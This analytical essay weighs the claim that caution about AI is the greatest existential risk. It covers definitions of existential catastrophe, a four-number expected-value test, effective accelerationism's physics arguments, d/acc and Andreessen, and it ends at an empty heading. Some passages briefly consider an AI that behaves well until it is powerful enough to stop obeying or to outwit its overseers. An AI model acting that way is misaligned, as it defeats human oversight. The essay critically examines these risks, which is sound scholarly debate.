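# The claim that caution about AI is itself the greatest existential risk

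## What the claim says and what it assumes

People who claim that caution about artificial intelligence (AI) is itself the greatest existential risk argue that slowing, pausing or regulating AI endangers humanity's future more than AI does. They are responding to a widespread worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The worry is that AGI might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, and that people might lose control of it or die because of it. Some people with this worry want governments to hold back development until it is safer.

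Some of these opponents belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and wants to speed up technological growth, above all in AI. Others are investors, philosophers or officials with no tie to it. The word "accelerationist" covers anyone who argues for developing AI faster or without new restraints. Salon (2024) listed what such people expect from AGI: cures for disease, an end to the climate crisis, even immortality and the settlement of the universe. Someone with those hopes would think it harmful for a rule to postpone AGI and disastrous for one to prevent it for ever.

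*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a short version of the claim. It starts from longtermism, the view that our effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and claims that "a future without advanced AI is one of perpetual technological stagnation". The essay argues that removing every natural threat to human survival, ending scarcity and settling other star systems all pose problems far beyond what people can solve at present. The argument depends mostly on the stagnation being perpetual, which would not be true of a world that got AI fifty years late.

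### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. In his more widely quoted definition, from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The risk is the chance, and the existential catastrophe is the event itself, a distinction that Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, found writers often blur. Bostrom sorted the catastrophes into four classes:

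- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses again and again, or levels off.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a form that is bad beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches technological maturity and then ruins its prospects before fulfilling them.

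Much of this list depends on the idea of technological maturity, which Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined existential catastrophe without reference to technology, as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. He set no exact threshold, but he required that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

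Neither definition requires anyone to die early. Ord's own example, which Convergence Analysis quotes, is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. If humanity could have become far more than it is, that decision would be a catastrophe. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer at once but may be locked into a terrible outcome. Accelerationists usually have this kind of catastrophe in mind. It is called curtailed potential, and it means that humanity survives but permanently falls far short of what it could have achieved. Cremer and Kemp draw an uncomfortable conclusion from Bostrom's definition, which puts a billion years of sustainable, fair life without major new technology in the same category as extinction by nuclear war next decade. The two are not equally bad, since a billion decent years are worth much more than none,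 but a peaceful, static world can still qualify as an existential catastrophe.

Permanence needs some care, because nobody can be certain that a state of affairs will last for ever. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship so secure that it has only about a 1% chance of ever falling. It would be odd to deny that this is a catastrophe on the strength of the 1%. So she favours a definition in terms of expected value, the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and then added up. Write E(V) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(V | C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(V | X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then, in a simplified form of her definition, C is an existential catastrophe when

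E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose a pause in AI development has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent ban, and a future without advanced AI is worth nothing. Under the formula, the pause then lowers expected value by about 5% through that route, far less than half. It carries an existential *risk*, but it would not be an existential *catastrophe* unless it became very unlikely to end.

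Greaves also discusses events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad, which Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt call existential eucatastrophes. One of her candidates is "friendly" advanced AI. If a very good AI future was always unlikely, its arrival would be a eucatastrophe, but its failure to arrive would be close to the status quo, and so not a catastrophe on her account. Losing that future removes a large share of what humanity could expect only if it was already fairly likely. An accelerationist who calls AI's absence a catastrophe must therefore be somewhat optimistic about where AI is heading by default.

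### Whose idea of potential

Anyone who measures catastrophe by lost value has to decide what is valuable, and Cremer and Kemp base their main objection on this. They trace the field's definitions to what they call the Techno-Utopian Approach, which combines a strong form of longtermism with total utilitarianism (the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being) and transhumanism (exploring enhanced, "posthuman" ways of living has value). Someone who rejects this combination may see nothing abhorrent in a long future without much new technology.

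Cremer and Kemp argue that most people reject this view. They cite one survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which found that 90% were men. This evidence is fairly indirect, since neither figure measures how the public feels about stagnation, and Cremer and Kemp call for more surveys on such questions. They also accept that an unusual view is not necessarily false.

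Ord seems to avoid the objection by leaving open what humanity's potential consists of. He proposes that humanity first reach safety and then settle the question in a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential until it is specified. For example, they say, a transhumanist who wants to overcome human biology will see slower technological progress as a risk, while other people will see faster progress as one.

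The objection is a bigger problem for accelerationists than for those who fear extinction. Cremer and Kemp grant that people with very different values can agree that extinction is bad, and they think the serious disagreement begins after that. So a warning that AI may kill everyone requires less moral agreement than a warning that a world without AI would waste humanity's potential.

Accelerationists can answer by citing Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that the loss of a vast future matters on many views besides utilitarianism, including views that prize relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. A view only has to add up value across people and not heavily discount goods because they are far in the future. The argument therefore applies to more people than Cremer and Kemp's description suggests, but not to those who doubt that people who might never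 exist should be counted.

### Delay, pause and permanent relinquishment

How much harm caution does depends on how long the world goes without advanced AI. A delay means it arrives later than it otherwise would. A pause is a deliberate halt intended to end on a set date or when a condition is met. Permanent relinquishment means nobody ever builds it. Ord's example of a catastrophe is permanent relinquishment, which he calls irrevocable. People who want to slow AI often ask for something weaker. For example, *What if we just didn't build AGI*, another forum essay, considers not building AGI "until we're far more confident in its safety", which is a pause despite the essay's title.

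Ord and Bostrom measure losses against humanity's whole potential, and on that scale a delay does almost no harm. The universe is expanding, so each year some galaxies pass beyond the reach of any future spacecraft. Ord calculates that the relative loss is about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a fifty-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of humanity's potential.

Bostrom reached a similar verdict in 2003, after making a strong case for speed. He estimated how much computation the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies could power and how much a simulated human life would need. He concluded that each second of delay in settling those stars forgoes about 10²⁹ possible lives. Counting only biological humans, the figure is still more than ten trillion a second. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or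 decades, so the chance of settling the stars at all matters far more than the date. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

Those sums rest on an impersonal view, which counts the good of all possible future people. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, and delay does serious harm because someone who dies during a thirty-year wait gets nothing from what comes after it. Bostrom argued that if advanced technology might greatly extend the lives of people now living, a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and should give speed more weight than a total utilitarian would. He modeled that trade-off in detail in 2026.

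### Lives, potential and freedom

Accelerationists who warn about the harm from caution may have any of three losses in mind: deaths that earlier AI could have prevented, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, or the loss of freedom and power to a tyrant or a rival. An argument that caution risks one of these losses seldom shows that it risks the others.

The simplest harm attributed to delay is loss of life. Salon quotes the accelerationist slogan that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and the charge that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. If AI would save those people, the death toll rises every year until the technology arrives. However large the toll, it is not existential, because humanity's future remains open.

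Some defenders of faster AI development base their case on this loss alone. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that people can reliably predict only short-term consequences, and it rejects imposing "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for speculative benefits over billions of years. This position is coherent and avoids the dispute over what humanity's potential is. But it is incompatible with the existential version of the claim, because a person who thinks the far future is too uncertain to guide policy cannot also claim to know that a pause would permanently shrink it.

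The loss described in the stagnation essay is a permanent loss of potential. It can happen without any deaths, and even a long delay causes it only if the delay never ends.

One version of the fear for freedom is that governments will build a worldwide authority to police AI and that it will become a tyranny. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis likens invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that would by default wreck the civilisation that discovers it. His suggested remedy is a stronger global government, which *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues would probably raise existential risk overall. Cremer and Kemp, who are not accelerationists, have a related worry that an authoritarian state could co-opt the surveillance and policing the remedy calls for. Such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, like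 the dystopias Ord describes. But this objection applies to one way of enforcing a slowdown, and a milder method might avoid it.

In the other version of the claim, a rival country or company ignores the slowdown and takes the lead. This is hard to combine with the fear of stagnation, because if a rival will build advanced AI anyway, caution in one place does not lead to a world without it. Someone can worry about both outcomes, but has to divide the probability between them.

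### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the existential version of the claim runs roughly as follows.

1. Humanity can fulfil most of its potential only with advanced AI.
2. Caution makes it likely that nobody will ever build advanced AI.
3. A future without advanced AI is an existential catastrophe.
4. The probability of that catastrophe exceeds the risk that caution removes.
5. Therefore caution raises existential risk overall.

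*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* notes that technological maturity, in the strict sense, includes having solved AGI, so a world without AGI is immature by definition. But the argument needs a factual claim, that people without advanced AI would never find another way to cure disease, guard against asteroids or live well in great numbers. The paper supports this claim with the size of those problems compared with our current abilities. That is a good reason to expect slow progress, but a weaker reason to expect that progress will never come, since the future in question may last millions of years.

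The premise about permanence requires more than an effective pause. Every later generation, including those that understood AI much better than we do, would have to keep refusing it in every country able to build it. The evidence on whether that could happen comes from the politics of pauses and from technologies that people have slowed before. Whether a future without AI would be a catastrophe depends on the contested judgements about value and on the baseline that Greaves describes.

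Even someone who grants all this can reject the comparison in the fourth premise. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* discusses Lewis Anslow's point that people tend to assume, without good reason, that technological stagnation is safer than acceleration. The paper agrees that this is a mistake, because the background risk of death or disaster continues while advanced AI is absent. But it adds that a person can accept this, and accept that AI would solve real problems, and still wonder whether to speed up, shut AI development down, or develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Both courses carry risk, and determining which risk is larger requires numbers.

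### A test with four numbers

Let p be the risk of an AI catastrophe if nobody slows development, and p′ the risk if people do slow it and eventually build the technology. Let q be the chance that the slowdown becomes permanent, and d the share of the future's value that delay destroys. Set the value of a good future with advanced AI at 1, and suppose for now that a catastrophe and a future without advanced AI are both worth almost nothing. Then

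- going ahead without slowing keeps, on average, 1 − p of the value;
- slowing keeps (1 − q) × (1 − p′) × (1 − d).

When the numbers are small, the products between them hardly matter, and slowing wins roughly when

p − p′ > q + d.

The left side is the safety gained by slowing, and the right side is what slowing loses. Suppose p = 10%, p′ = 6% and d is close to 0. Going ahead keeps 90% of the value. If q is 3%, slowing keeps 0.97 × 0.94, or about 91.2%, so slowing is better. If q is 5%, it keeps 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89.3%, so going ahead is better. The two options are equal when q is about 4.3%.

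So the accelerationist does not need the second premise's claim that permanence is likely. With these figures, a chance of one in twenty is enough. Nor does the accelerationist have to think AI is safe, since someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% can consistently oppose a slowdown. The case for a slowdown depends on how much of the risk it removes. If it only cuts p from 10% to 9%, a q of little more than 1% is enough to make it the worse choice. If it cuts p from 50% to 30%, q would have to exceed 28%.

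Under this test, an accelerationist can be right that slowing is the worse policy and still be wrong that caution is the greatest existential risk. At q = 5%, slowing is the worse policy, but the 6% AI risk that remains after slowing is still larger than the risk that the slowdown never ends. For caution to be literally the greater existential risk, q would have to exceed p, which is 10% here.

Some of the other fears fit into the same four numbers. A rival who builds carelessly while others hold back makes p′ larger, because slowing then reduces the risk by less. A world authority that becomes a tyranny adds to q if it keeps AI from ever being built, and to p′ if it uses AI to stay in power. Background risk goes into d. If, purely for illustration, that risk is a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year and advanced AI would end it, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point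 to d. With q at 3%, slowing then keeps about 90.3% of the value and is only narrowly the better choice. The near-zero d that follows from Ord's and Bostrom's calculations about the cosmic future therefore holds only if the wait itself is safe, and only on the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, the people who die during the wait make up much of what there is to lose.

Finally, q matters less if a future without superintelligence could still be good. If such a future kept half the value, a 5% chance of permanently going without superintelligence would be only about as bad as a 2.5% chance of losing everything.

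## Effective accelerationism and the idea that failing to grow is the catastrophe

The founders of e/acc would reject the idea that a future without superintelligence might keep half its value. They believe that a civilisation that stops growing starts to die, and claim that physics supports this. Their theory also changes what has to survive, so a halt to growth is a catastrophe but human extinction need not be.

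### From a joke on Twitter to a manifesto

In May 2022 someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter. Some replies were enthusiastic and others asked what it meant, according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about AI. In a live discussion in March 2023, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos recalled that the group had decided to "troll them a bit". A member who wrote as Swarthy published the first post, and on 10 July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, another anonymous member, published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

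In December 2023 Forbes reported that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Its evidence included matching voice recordings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), condemned the unmasking even though he thinks Verdon's policies could kill everyone. Verdon confirmed the story and introduced his company, Extropic, which designs chips that use thermodynamics to run AI. He therefore stands to profit if AI grows quickly, but he founded the company at about the time he wrote the notes and gives much the same reasons for both.

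Some of e/acc's slogans are deliberate exaggerations. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and others, Verdon explained that he had picked the position furthest from the prevailing view of AI risk, regardless of his own opinions, because social media rewards extremes. But he still sincerely defends the physics.

### From thermodynamics to free markets

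Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as that in sunlight or food. Using it up produces entropy, which is roughly disorder. According to England's theory, matter that receives a steady supply of free energy, like a pond in the sun, can rearrange itself to absorb more. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. On this account, living things copy themselves because more copies use up more energy.

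Intelligence is a faster version of the same process. Evolution takes many generations to find a new source of energy, while an animal with a brain can find one in an afternoon. People then form larger units, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Because markets shift resources towards the units that prove useful, Verdon and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too. They credit this idea to Nick Land, the British philosopher whose accelerationism gave e/acc the second half of its name.

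They conclude that competition among many different actors finds better uses for energy than central planning does, and they cite a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher that links the speed of adaptation to variety. Regulators, they say, have incomplete information and use crude models of a chaotic system. They argue that total surveillance would not help, because officials would still need models simple enough for people to understand, and that a hierarchy fails if someone corrupts the top of it. Worst of all, in their view, regulators suppress variety to make society easier to control, and a uniform society eventually loses to an adaptive one. They therefore call trying to hold civilisation in a "static equilibrium" "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

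That last step applies to a civilisation that stays as it is, but not obviously to one that waits ten years before building a particular kind of AI and keeps changing in other ways. Verdon blurred the two in a December 2023 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He described a choice between building AI and never building it, and said that if we never build it, "we leave all the potential upside on the table". When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground, Verdon replied that the market would be cautious by itself. He did not estimate what a delay would lose.

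### What has to survive

The standard definition of existential catastrophe concerns humanity and its potential, but Verdon wants to minimise existential risk "to life itself, as a whole", a phrase the philosopher Émile Torres quotes in *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, 2023). In their notes, Verdon and bayeslord declare no special allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to need other materials to reach the stars. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestor species had feared its successors.

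Effective accelerationists measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. Verdon told Fridman that a Type 1 civilisation produces as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, a Type 2 civilisation uses the Sun's whole output, and a Type 3 civilisation does the same for a galaxy. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth. At 2% growth a year, we would reach Type 1 in roughly 450 years. A ten-year halt to all growth would delay that by ten years, but a permanent halt would mean never getting there, so even by e/acc's own measure nearly all of the loss comes from the halt being permanent.

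The energy measure also gives some odd verdicts.

| Outcome | Standard definition | Energy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and conscious machines spread through the galaxy | Catastrophe if "humanity" means our species | Success |
| Humans die out and unconscious machines spread through the galaxy | Catastrophe | Success |
| A permanent tyranny keeps growing | Catastrophe | Success |
| Humans live well for a million years without growing | Catastrophe if most of their potential is lost | Failure |

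Verdon does not accept all of these conclusions. He and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about unconscious machines because conscious ones would outcompete them, but they offer no evidence for this. He also told Fridman that authoritarian control of AI was "the darkest timeline". So he seems either to value consciousness and freedom as well as energy, or to be confident that they always come with it.

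Verdon prefers energy to pleasure as a measure because he considers it objective and hard to game. People can raise their pleasure by scrolling through videos all day, he says, while their civilisation decays. But a civilisation could also game an energy measure by burning fuel for nothing. And if it invented machines that did the same thinking with a tenth of the power, it would move down the scale unless it used the energy it saved. Verdon came close to conceding this in 2026, when he multiplied watts by intelligence per watt and called the result, total intelligence, "the ultimate good". Intelligence is much harder to measure than watts, so the new measure loses most of the objectivity that he valued in energy.

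Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the aim of e/acc as speeding up the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines. Mowshowitz thinks Verdon accepts human extinction as an acceptable tradeoff, but estimates that only about 15% of people who use the e/acc label agree. One reader replied that Verdon expects markets to produce well-behaved AI, so he can be relaxed about what replaces humans without expecting AI to kill anyone.

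Verdon's words mostly fit the reader's account. He told Fridman that people would most likely merge with AI and exist alongside machines with no tie to biology, and in 2026 he spoke of a "symbiotic outcome". But he also told Manifold that humans who stay as they are will gradually die out, and that he is at peace with every path. He does not appear to want extinction, but he does not treat preventing it as the goal.

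### What England's physics supports

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, which the chemist Gavin Crooks derived in the late 1990s. For a small system in surroundings at a constant temperature,

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the process releases, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backwards, which is why nobody has seen an egg unscramble. In 2013 England used this relation to work out the least entropy that something must produce in order to copy itself, given how fast it multiplies and how fast its copies fall apart. He later proposed that matter under steady driving from outside can drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy.

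This is much weaker than what Verdon and bayeslord need. Crooks's formula compares a process with its reversal, but they use it to compare one future with another. That comparison also requires knowing how stable each future is and how easily the system can get there. Petrol in a sealed can would produce a lot of entropy by burning, but it can sit there for years because nothing lights it. England's result about copying is a minimum, and it does not imply that organisms that produce more entropy do better. In later experiments with swarms of small robots, England and his collaborators found that driven matter can settle into the arrangements that the driving disturbs least.

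Life is not especially necessary for producing entropy either, since a bare planet also turns sunlight into waste heat. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with collectors would produce more, because it would catch light that now escapes into space, and nothing in physics forbids this. But astronomers have seen no sign of such a civilisation anywhere, which is hard to explain if the universe strongly favours them.

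Torres calls England's theory highly speculative, doubts that Verdon understands it properly, and points out that England does not extend it to companies or capitalism. The extension could still be a useful analogy, but it needs support from evidence about economies, and thermodynamics does not make it more certain.

Since then Verdon has also drawn on the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In Friston's theory, "free energy" measures roughly how badly an organism's model predicts what it senses, and organisms keep it low. Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as it can. Good predictors may well find more food and fuel, as he suggests, but the two quantities are different, so a theory about reducing one doesn't directly support accumulating the other.

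### What Fisher's theorem supports

Fisher's theorem says that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A simplified version takes one line to prove. Suppose type i makes up a share pᵢ of a population and grows at a constant rate rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average growth rate. A type gains share when it grows faster than average, so pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The average therefore changes at the rate

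Σ rᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) = the variance of r.

If half the population grows by 1% a year and half by 3%, the average is 2% and the variance is 0.0001, so the average rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If everyone grows at 2%, the average does not rise. Fisher's own version covers only the variation that genes pass on in a simple additive way, and only the change that selection causes, so average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse.

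Verdon and bayeslord are right that variety helps a population adapt, but in Fisher's setting it helps because the slower-growing types die out while the others survive. Markets work somewhat like this, since a bad company goes bankrupt and its rivals take its customers. A technology that could kill everyone is different, because humanity is a single population and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

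Hsu put a version of this to Verdon in 2026. He suggested that people who fear AI would welcome as much variance as possible if someone reduced the chance of the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions come from the unpredictable events at the extremes. That is often true of research funding but less true of investing, which Verdon uses as a comparison when he says that people who stay out of the market are safe but never grow rich. An investor in shares can lose only the stake, and a sensible one does not bet everything on one company. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of total ruin every year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, however good the other years are.

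The argument against central control is stronger. No office could plan a modern economy in detail, for roughly the reasons the notes give. But a simple limit requires much less knowledge than a plan. Verdon has moved towards this view. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is important. He said that because little information reaches the top of a society, only a few simple instructions should come down, and he gave the example of a central bank that makes one choice. He still thinks no regulation is best for now. Yet a cap on the size of AI systems would be a simple instruction of this kind, so his objection to a cap has to rest on the harm it would do or the difficulty of enforcing it.

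### Whether a tendency is a reason

Even if the physics were sound, there is still Torres's objection that Verdon moves from what is the case to what ought to be. A reader of the notes made the same objection by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things.

Verdon's usual answer is that thermodynamics is like gravity, and that people may disbelieve in it but cannot opt out. That is true, but people can accept gravity and still build stairs to climb against it. The answer also creates a problem for the claim that caution is the great danger. Verdon told Manifold that nobody can stop progress, which would mean that a pause cannot stop it and so cannot be a catastrophe. Yet he says in the same interview that the way to have a bad future is to "freak out, shut everything down". If a pause can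 stop progress, the appeal to thermodynamics does not settle very much.

The two remarks are compatible if he means that some group will keep growing whatever happens, and the only question is whether we belong to it. His slogan "accelerate or die" is then advice to anyone who wants to survive, but it does not show that caution threatens the whole future, because growth would continue elsewhere. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) also objects that this sort of talk puts a supposedly inevitable technology above human dignity.

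In his more careful answer, Verdon tries to derive value from persistence. He says pain is a noisy signal that an organism may die, so it makes more sense to aim directly at lasting as long as possible. That may explain why animals evolved to feel pain, but a woman with a painful condition that will never kill her still has a reason to want relief, even if it would not lengthen her life. Verdon objects that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, but neither is goodness. We can measure how much energy a civilisation captures, but that measurement can't show that capturing more is better.

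Life can also persist without growth. Bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years without climbing the Kardashev scale. Verdon would reply that they cannot protect themselves from future threats. He gave Hsu the example of a civilisation that holds technology back and is wiped out by an asteroid, while one that accelerated can defend itself. This is a good argument for developing such defences eventually. But Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million, so waiting twenty years adds almost no risk. NASA also changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, without superintelligence.

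### Safety as a cover for power

Verdon's other main argument, which does not depend on physics, is that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", as he told Fridman. He said a government can always ask for a little more control in exchange for a little more safety, until it watches everything. He added that he was not accusing anyone of corruption yet. He ranks the concentration of AI in a few hands among the biggest existential risks, a fear that Peter Thiel shares and takes further.

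The worry is reasonable, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But whether someone could abuse a safety policy has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Verdon also accepts some safety measures that don't concentrate power. He thinks whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expects independent auditors to appear because customers will want them.

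Verdon needs a separate reason to think the risk is small, and Torres quotes him putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or near zero. If he is right, slowing down would gain almost nothing, and even a slight chance of a permanent halt would make it a mistake. His main reason is market selection. Fridman raised an argument by the researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection favours AI systems over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that companies run the AI systems that people find useful, so the market can tame AI much as people turned wolves into dogs.

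Selection by customers works best on faults that show up often and early, such as a chatbot's wrong answers. It would do little about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop obeying, because by then customers could no longer switch. Verdon also told Fridman that nobody can calculate the probability of doom because the world is too chaotic, yet he said in the same conversation that tyranny was much likelier than doom and that the future would statistically be better. If chaos makes the probability of doom impossible to calculate, it should also make those two predictions less reliable.

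Verdon also argues that worrying about AI makes it more dangerous. He told Manifold that people who feared humanlike AI described it so vividly that talented people joined the labs to build it, which helped produce the present situation. People worried about AI risk did help found leading labs, so the argument has some force against those who race to build AI in order to make it safe, but not against people who want the labs to stop. Verdon also expects that even if China and America agreed to a pause, they would secretly carry on. If so, a pause might be useless or unfair, but it would not bring permanent stagnation.

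### Choosing what to accelerate

In November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technology, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, replied to the accelerationists in *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with them about most technology. He thinks that ending ageing and disease may seem as utopian today as putting a computer in nearly everything would have seemed in 1945. But he treats AI as different from earlier inventions because it may produce minds more capable than ours, and he takes the risk of extinction seriously.

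Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. His main test is whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. He wants to speed up the protective kind, and he gives examples from several areas:

- infrastructure that keeps working in a war or disaster;
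- vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection of new diseases;
- secure software and cryptography;
- tools that help people to judge what is true without a central censor.

He also argues, on political grounds, that people who can defend themselves cheaply have less need of a powerful state to protect them, and he cites the mountains that helped Switzerland stay independent. Better defences address both Verdon's fear of centralised power and his opponents' fear of catastrophe. On the four-number test in the previous section, they lower the risk from AI without any chance of a permanent halt.

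Buterin disagrees with e/acc most clearly about delay. He ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather have one particular group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten more years for it. The majority chose to wait in all nine. His followers are not a random sample, but many of them are technology enthusiasts who distrust governments, and they did not think a ten-year delay was the worst possible outcome.

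Whether d/acc can work depends on timing and on how cleanly one can separate defence from attack. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Clean air protects against a virus that an AI system designed, but not against other ways an AI system might outwit its overseers. If companies can build superintelligence before the defences are ready, Buterin's approach either fails or needs a slowdown. Enforcing the slowdown would bring back the concentration of power that he wants to avoid.

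Verdon did not reject d/acc when he spoke to Fridman, describing it as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and the AI safety movement. He said that the best balance between central and dispersed control lies somewhere in the middle, and that he was pushing hard in one direction because the debate had tilted the other way. The two men were still arguing in April 2026, when they debated on a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

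### One utopia, two estimates of the danger

Torres thinks the quarrel between e/acc and its longtermist opponents is a family dispute. Both want to build AGI, spread through space and climb the Kardashev scale, and neither insists that biological beings be the ones to do it. Both also fear stagnation. Verdon has written that "deceleration is the real killer", and Torres finds nearly the same worry in the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who fears that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. Torres thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. People who study the harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions and the exploitation of workers, hold very different views from both camps.

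Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, is harsher, describing both philosophies as a thin veneer over the technology industry's usual impulses. That may explain why the ideas became popular, but it does not show that they are false. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who defended Verdon, had also heard the quarrel described as "transhumanist infighting", so hostile critics are not the only people who see the resemblance.

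Torres is right that the two sides want the same future, and people who don't want that future have little reason to call a static world a catastrophe. But two people who want the same galactic civilisation can still support opposite policies if one thinks AGI has almost no chance of killing everyone and the other thinks the chance is one in ten.

Longtermists can also reply to Verdon on his own terms. He told Fridman that we owe it to the people whom a larger civilisation could support to bring about the "greater grander future". Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* makes a similar argument but concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Verdon can avoid that conclusion if the risk from AI is near zero, or if the delay would never end.

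## Marc Andreessen and the charge that delay kills

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2023 he made the case for speed to a much larger audience than Verdon had reached. His manifesto that October ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with Jezos and bayeslord. But he argues mainly from economic history, and he accuses people who slow AI down of killing those it would have saved.

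Andreessen now has influence in Washington. When he appeared in June 2026 on *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS, the institute introduced him as a member of the President's council of advisers on science and technology.

### A duty to build AI

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen argues that intelligence improves almost everything in life and is the reason most of us no longer live in mud huts. He says AI will multiply that intelligence, giving every child a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. He therefore calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves", our children and our future.

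He then addresses five common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can handle it. He calls the fear of extinction a "category error". He says AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

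People who fear AI mostly worry that a very capable system will pursue a target its builders did not intend. That doesn't require life or feelings, since a guided missile steers towards a target without either. In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he discusses tutors but as mere code when he discusses danger. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

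The toaster comparison has also aged badly, because AI agents work towards goals, even if they feel nothing. In May 2026, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed the rise of these agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*.

People can share Andreessen's hopes for AI without accepting his view of the danger. In *Why AI May Not Save the World*, a reply to Andreessen, a private-equity investor called himself "MASSIVELY bullish on AI" and suggested that it might let people live almost indefinitely, but he thought Andreessen's understanding of AI was superficial at best.

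Andreessen saves for last what he calls the "single greatest risk of AI", that China wins global dominance in it. He also says that AI is "like air" and that only a totalitarian world government could stop its spread. If he is right about that, Western caution might let China dominate AI, but it would not leave humanity without it.

### Baptists and bootleggers

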